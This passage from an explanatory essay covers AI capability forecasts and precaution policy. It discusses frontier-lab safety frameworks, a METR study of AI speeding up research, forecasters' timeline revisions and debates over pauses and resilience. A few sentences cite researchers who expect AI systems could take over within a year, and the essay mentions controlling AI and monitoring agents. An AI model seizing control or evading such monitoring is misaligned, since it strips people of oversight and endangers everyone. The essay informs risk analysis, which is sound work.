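The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels without attaching dates to them. AI reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "Critical" level is for OpenAI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This criterion measures the trend in retrospect, so several generations' worth of progress might have occurred by the time OpenAI could confirm it had been met.

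The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a forecast. The company sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches them. Deciding how far below to set the thresholds requires assuming how much models will improve before the next round of tests, as in the calculation above.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have already built. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also lists forecasts of general trends, such as growth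 in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, among the information a company can use to assess risk.

This is the weak form of extrapolation. A company that expects its models to level off can say so, but it has to express that as dates and justify them, as extrapolators do. Somebody who suspends judgement could presumably give a very wide range of dates, so regulators would at least know not to rely on a late one.

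### Forecasts after METR's November study

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, led several prominent forecasters to move their dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo had already done so once that year, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

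In November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, so he moved it earlier. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028, and named METR's report as the biggest single influence. They reasoned partly that, if METR is right, the acceleration came five months earlier than in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They had expected benchmark trends to slow if anything, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up like this one at about 4%.

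Ajeya Cotra reasons from the size of the speed-up to how much AI must be helping researchers, in four steps.

1. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold.
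3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This raises her estimate to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.
4. Better AI should speed up researchers further, which would bring still better AI.

Her tenfold figure is about double the estimate in the section on causes, mainly because she gives labour less weight relative to experiments. She compares it to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that researchers get ten times as much done has a reason to doubt that progress has doubled, or that AI is the main cause.

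The fourth step produces the most alarming dates. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the speed-up keeps growing, 80,000 Hours says, the next two years' worth of progress could take six months, the two years' worth after that three months, and the next six weeks. These periods never add up to more than 12 months, however long the series continues, so progress would become infinite by October 2027.

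*AI 2027* relies on the same kind of curve, with doubling times that shrink, and the date here is just as sensitive to the rate of shrinking. If each block of progress takes 20% less time than the last, instead of 50% less, the series lasts four years instead of one. If each takes 10% less, it lasts nine years, and if the blocks stop shrinking, it never ends. METR measured only one change of pace, which isn't enough to determine which rate is right. Cotra calls the one-year date the result of a "naive extrapolation".

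Paul Christiano also thinks that very rapid progress may be close and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He calls for a pause until researchers are much better at controlling AI systems and companies are much better at securing them. The timing helps explain why he and others who share his view want a pause and not just better preparation. If the danger could arrive within a year, an 18-month project started today may finish too late, however cheap it is, unless AI development slows down.

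Two other researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also took METR's report seriously. Ryan Greenblatt said he had been badly wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026, and now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks AI would then probably take over.

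These revisions aren't independent. They all rest largely on the same METR report, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. The fact that several forecasters moved in the same direction therefore adds little to the evidence from the report itself.

### Why others did not move

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to 80,000 Hours. Shlegeris replies that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that Anthropic redacted all of METR's analysis except the scores.

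The reply is fair, but readers can't see the evidence it relies on. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who found that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". How far readers should change their view therefore depends on how much they trust METR's judgement. METR depends on AI companies for access, and it disclosed in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to people who work at those companies.

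Public data allow a partial check of METR's result. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used them expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced by it. OpenAI's November data, however, show a much smaller speed-up, and Mother Jones reports that they strengthened the case of critics who doubt a runaway intelligence explosion.

METR's report gave other people little reason to change their views, because they already believed the companies' own accounts of how much AI was helping.

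Someone can also accept METR's figure in full and still reject the one-year forecasts. A doubling in speed brings every milestone on the curve closer, which raises the first factor in the risk calculation, but it doesn't show that the speed will double again. According to the estimates for OpenAI in the section on causes, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and even full automation of research would make progress only 2.4 times as fast. Someone who accepts those estimates should expect each milestone months or a few years earlier than before, and should start an 18-month project sooner, but needn't expect superintelligence in 2027.

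### Caution on a 1% chance

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues for precautions without relying on any particular trend. He thinks humanity will eventually build artificial superintelligence, since nothing in principle prevents it, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He concludes that we should assign at least a 1% chance to its arrival within five years. In his view, if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will build a technology we can't be confident of surviving, we face a credible near-term risk that warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

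A critic who debated him online answered that the starting probability should be far below 1% for any single decade. The critic argued that today's language models lack abilities superintelligence would need, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning it, so their progress is no evidence that superintelligence is near. The critic also cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. The field seemed to be moving fast then too, but the first general-purpose electronic computer wasn't built for another hundred years.

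Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in other decades. Lovelace could reasonably have considered her own time more promising than most and still been 99% sure that an obstacle would soon appear. Another participant started from a cautious 25% chance over the next century, spread it evenly over ten decades, and cut the result for the coming decade by a factor of five, which still left a 0.5% chance.

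Chappell's argument is strong against people who ignore the risk because they think it unlikely. In the decision example, a 1% chance of needing the defences justifies spending up to a hundredth of the loss they would prevent. But his 1% is only the chance that superintelligence arrives. If the chance of disaster after that is one in ten, the limit falls to a thousandth, which is still a very large sum when the possible loss is everyone's life.

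The argument is much less useful for choosing between precautions, because it doesn't show that any particular one would work. The critic doubted that anyone can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. That doubt applies less to measures for systems already in use, such as protecting models from theft or monitoring what agents do inside a company.

### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, a rapid improvement in AI may leave them too little time to protect people.

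The report doesn't recommend which risk governments should take, but it describes two ways to make the choice less stark. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when specified evidence appears, which is how Anthropic's threshold is meant to work. The other is to shift the burden of proof to developers by requiring them to show that a model is safe before they release it.

Agreeing on measures in advance is attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same agreement. An official who expects AI to level off can more easily accept a costly measure that takes effect at a horizon of 88 hours than one that takes effect today, because they doubt that it will ever apply. The agreement still fails if the measure takes effect too late to work, so setting the threshold requires an estimate of the growth rate.

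### Defences that pay for themselves

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely on policies that don't need a forecast. They argue for resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever the cause. Policies that build resilience include stronger cybersecurity, protection for whistleblowers, public reporting of AI failures, and research that reduces uncertainty about the risks.

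The decision rule shows when such a policy really needs no forecast. If the defences also bring a benefit *B* even when AI never becomes dangerous, the condition becomes

*p* > (*C* − *B*)/*L*

Suppose the $1 billion of cyber defences would also save $800 million by stopping ordinary criminals. The threshold then falls from 5% to 1%, and all three officials build them. If the defences saved more than $1 billion this way, they would be worth building even if AI-run attacks were impossible.

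This is a good reason to start with resilience, and Chappell has no reason to object, but resilience doesn't cover every concern. Protecting a model's files against the best-funded foreign intelligence services does little good unless the model is dangerous or valuable enough to steal. For a measure like that, *B* is small, so the decision depends on *p* again. Resilience policies also need a forecast when the budget is limited, because the government has to estimate how strong attacks may become and decide which defences it needs first.

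Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of existential risk only when governments use them to make policy, and say they may help companies and other private decision makers. Their argument therefore counts against a government restricting everyone else because of an expected trend, but not against Anthropic tightening its own security because of one.

### What a false alarm costs

An official who follows the decision rule will often look foolish. If they build defences whenever *p* is 5%, the defences will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. If each project costs $1 billion and the one that matters prevents $20 billion of damage, the official breaks even. But the public sees 19 wasted projects for every useful one and may refuse to pay for the next. Choosing cheaper measures, or ones with other benefits, helps to keep public support.

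Precautions also burden some people more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give something up because of a speculative risk, and a government would have to persuade them that this was justified. A long pause in AI development would delay whatever medicines or other useful work better models would have produced, and if no danger was coming, the delay would have no benefit to offset that.

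How easily a measure can be undone also matters. A government can end a six-month pause on a set date, or extend it if new evidence is alarming. A licensing system that leaves two or three companies in control of powerful models would be harder to reverse, because those companies would have a reason to defend the system and the money to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power therefore applies more strongly to permanent restrictions than to short delays.

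False alarms also become more likely if people build in caution twice. Forecasting contests often use a scoring rule with an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but only a tiny penalty for exaggerating a small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster therefore does best to report the high end of their range. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. A government that multiplies such a forecast by a very large loss adds caution a second time. In the example, an official who estimated the risk at 3% but reported 6% to be safe would push a $1 billion project over the 5% threshold. The decision rule already accounts for the size of the loss, so *p* should be the official's best estimate, with no safety margin added.
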